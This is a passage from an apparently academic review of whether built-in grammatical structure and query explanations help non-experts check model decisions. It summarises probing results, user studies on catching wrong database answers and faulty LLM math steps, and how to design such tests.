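The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and use a probe to recover a tree from its internal states. This does not reduce the model's accuracy and needs no parser once the probe has been trained, but recovering a tree does not prove that the model used it.

Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez fine-tuned several versions of a sentiment model on English hotel reviews, then trained probes to recover each word's dependency label, such as "subject". During training, one version had received the parser's labels at the step that sets how much weight each word gets in the sentiment prediction. Another had been trained to make the internal vectors of words with the same label more similar.

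| Version | Labels the probe recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No grammar | 46.2% | 90.6% |
| Labels supplied when weighting words | 29.8% | 91.4% |
| Labels supplied, plus the added objective | 90.4% | 93.1% |

A probe could recover less syntax from the version that was only given the labels than from the one that never saw any. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez suggest that the model relied on the labels directly instead of storing the same information in its word vectors. Its decisions were as good as before, so the amount of syntax a probe can find is weak evidence of how the model reached them.

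The last version also gave most attention to adverbs and adjectives and least to words like "the", much as someone writing sentiment rules would. The paper takes this as evidence that the model uses syntax to judge sentiment. Given the dispute about attention, it is better evidence that the model's behaviour looks sensible than that a person could use attention to check a verdict. All these figures come from single training runs.

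### Queries that non-experts can and cannot read

Systems that answer questions from a database meet the dependence condition in a different way. A neural network translates the question into a formal query, and an ordinary program runs the query on the data. The answer depends entirely on the query, so people can check everything after the translation, although they can't see why the network produced that query. These systems support the claim that readable designs need not be less accurate better than sentiment rules do, because the builder can use the most accurate network available for the translation.

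Checking the query can also reveal an error that isn't visible in the answer. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) gives the example of a question about the last year a football team played in a certain league. One candidate query looked for the latest year in that league, and another looked for the earliest year in which the team had its best result in a cup. Both returned the correct answer, 2004, but the second would fail on almost any other table.

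Few people can read formal queries, so the system behind that paper translates them, for example turning "R[Year].Country.Greece" into "value in column Year where column Country is Greece". In the main experiment, 35 crowd workers each saw 20 questions. Each question came with a table and seven candidate queries in this translated form, and colours marked the table cells each query used. The workers had to choose the correct query or reject all seven, and they succeeded 78.4% of the time. Non-experts who saw only the formal notation failed to identify the correct queries, though the paper gives no figure for this.

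In 308 of the 700 trials, none of the seven queries was correct. Judging from the overall success rate, workers accepted a wrong query in about 71 of these trials (23%). Even so, their choices were correct 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the system's first choice.

In a smaller comparison within the same study, making the explanations easier to read saved time but did not improve accuracy. Ten workers with the coloured cells took 16.2 minutes on average for their 20 questions, while ten with only the plain-language version took 24.7. No group judged the answers without an explanation, so the study can't show that explanations helped people catch errors.

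Plain language has limits too. *SQLucid* (2024) cites the objection that such descriptions become too long to be useful when the query is complex.

### Explanations that did not help people catch errors

Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, compared groups of students who saw different amounts of information about a database system's answers. The 97 students, who had no programming background, judged 30 answers, of which 17 were right and 13 wrong. All of them saw the question, the answer, some sample rows from the database and the system's confidence score. One group also saw which words of the question had influenced the system most. Another saw those words and a step-by-step description of the query in plain English.

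| Explanation | People | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 30 | 68.8% | 50.5% | 18.3 |
| With influential words | 32 | 68.6% | 51.5% | 17.1 |
| With influential words and plain-English steps | 35 | 72.8% | 54.7% | 18.0 |

The difference in the last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Seeing the steps did not improve it, because people who saw them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. About 60% of judgements were correct in every group, only slightly above the 56.7% that someone would get by accepting every answer.

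Participants caught 45.3% of the wrong answers with the steps and 49.5% without them. This 4.2-point gap is too small to show that the steps made people worse at catching errors. With 13 wrong answers per person, the gap has a standard error of about 3.4 points from sampling error alone, and more if some participants were more trusting than others.

The confidence score may have made the steps less helpful, since the system was overconfident whether it was right or wrong. The participants also had little to check the steps against because the database was unfamiliar. They could read "keep the rows where the airport code is AKO" but could not always tell whether that step was correct.

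People detected more errors when they could verify each step themselves. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems and looked for the faulty step. They detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text, 80.6% in interactive text that coloured the numbers and showed one step at a time, 82.5% in an interactive format like computer code, and 85.6% in an interactive diagram linking each value to those it came from. They were also slightly faster with the diagram, taking 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for ordinary text.

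This is the most encouraging result for explicit structure, but the structure explains only part of the gain. All three new formats added colours, a summary of the problem and buttons, so the fairest comparison is between the diagram and the interactive text, a difference of five points. The researchers had also planted the errors, and nine in ten solutions in their collection contained one. People who find a mistake nearly every time they look will probably keep looking, unlike people using a system that is usually right. Checking a diagram of arithmetic also differs from checking a parse tree, because most adults can check that 10 × 6 is 60 but few can check an adverbial modifier.

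Asking people about one part of the structure at a time may be a better use of their attention. In *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2019), a database system asked its users questions and corrected its query according to their answers. Three graduate students with only basic knowledge of the query language tried it on 100 examples for each of three underlying systems, and their answers improved all three. Their answers helped less than answers from simulated users. With one system, 63.3% of queries were correct after real answers and 77.0% after simulated ones. A later experiment with 26 participants, in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), found that existing error-handling methods had clear limitations on complex questions.

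Surveys of whether users like an explanation can't show whether it helps them check the model's decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation may increase people's trust in a system without improving their understanding of it. Similarly, in Rai and colleagues' study, people who saw the fullest explanation were more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones.

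### A parse that directs the reviewer

A system can use parses to decide what people should look at, instead of showing them every parse. The tool that Youm and colleagues use to repair role labels, mentioned earlier, does this using the annotation scheme's rule that each role may occur only once per verb. If the system labels both "several kinds" and "of microbes" as the thing acted on, it is clear that at least one label is wrong, even without knowing the right answer.

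The tool merges neighbouring stretches with the same role if both depend on the same word, if one is a prepositional phrase that modifies the other, or if one lies inside the phrase headed by the other. In the example, "of microbes" modifies "several kinds", so the tool merges them into "several kinds of microbes". If the parse shows none of these connections, the tool flags the sentence for a person.

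The tool could repair or flag only about 8% of the wrongly labelled words that the researchers examined. The rest involved no repeated role, so a reviewer who relied on the flags would miss them.

The figures also leave out false alarms, because the researchers counted only words they already knew to be wrong. In normal use the tool would have to examine all of the output, where a bad parse could lead it to merge phrases that should be separate. The paper reports no experiment with reviewers, so it doesn't show whether they correct the flagged sentences accurately or save any time. The idea is still attractive because people have to check only a specific conflict instead of a whole tree, and the parse needs to be right only about two phrases.

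### How to test checking directly

A builder who adds structure so that people can check the model's decisions should measure how many errors people catch. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of users who can read queries, ends with the question of whether they notice when a query runs normally but returns the wrong result. It proposes planting such queries and counting how many of them users catch.

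A test of a model with built-in grammar should compare four groups of reviewers. The first sees only the model's decision, the second sees the decision with its parse, and the third sees the decision with the same information in plain language. The fourth sees the decision with an equally detailed parse from a different analysis of the sentence. If the fourth group catches as many errors as the second, the real parse may have helped only by slowing people down. Errors should be about as common in the test as in actual use. The builder also needs to count the correct decisions that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

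Such a test has to be large. If people catch about half of the errors without help, the test needs roughly 1,600 judgements of wrong decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of five percentage points. Rai and colleagues had between 390 and 455. A builder who can't collect 1,600 per group can still look for a large effect, and only a large effect is likely to justify parsing every sentence for the reader's benefit.
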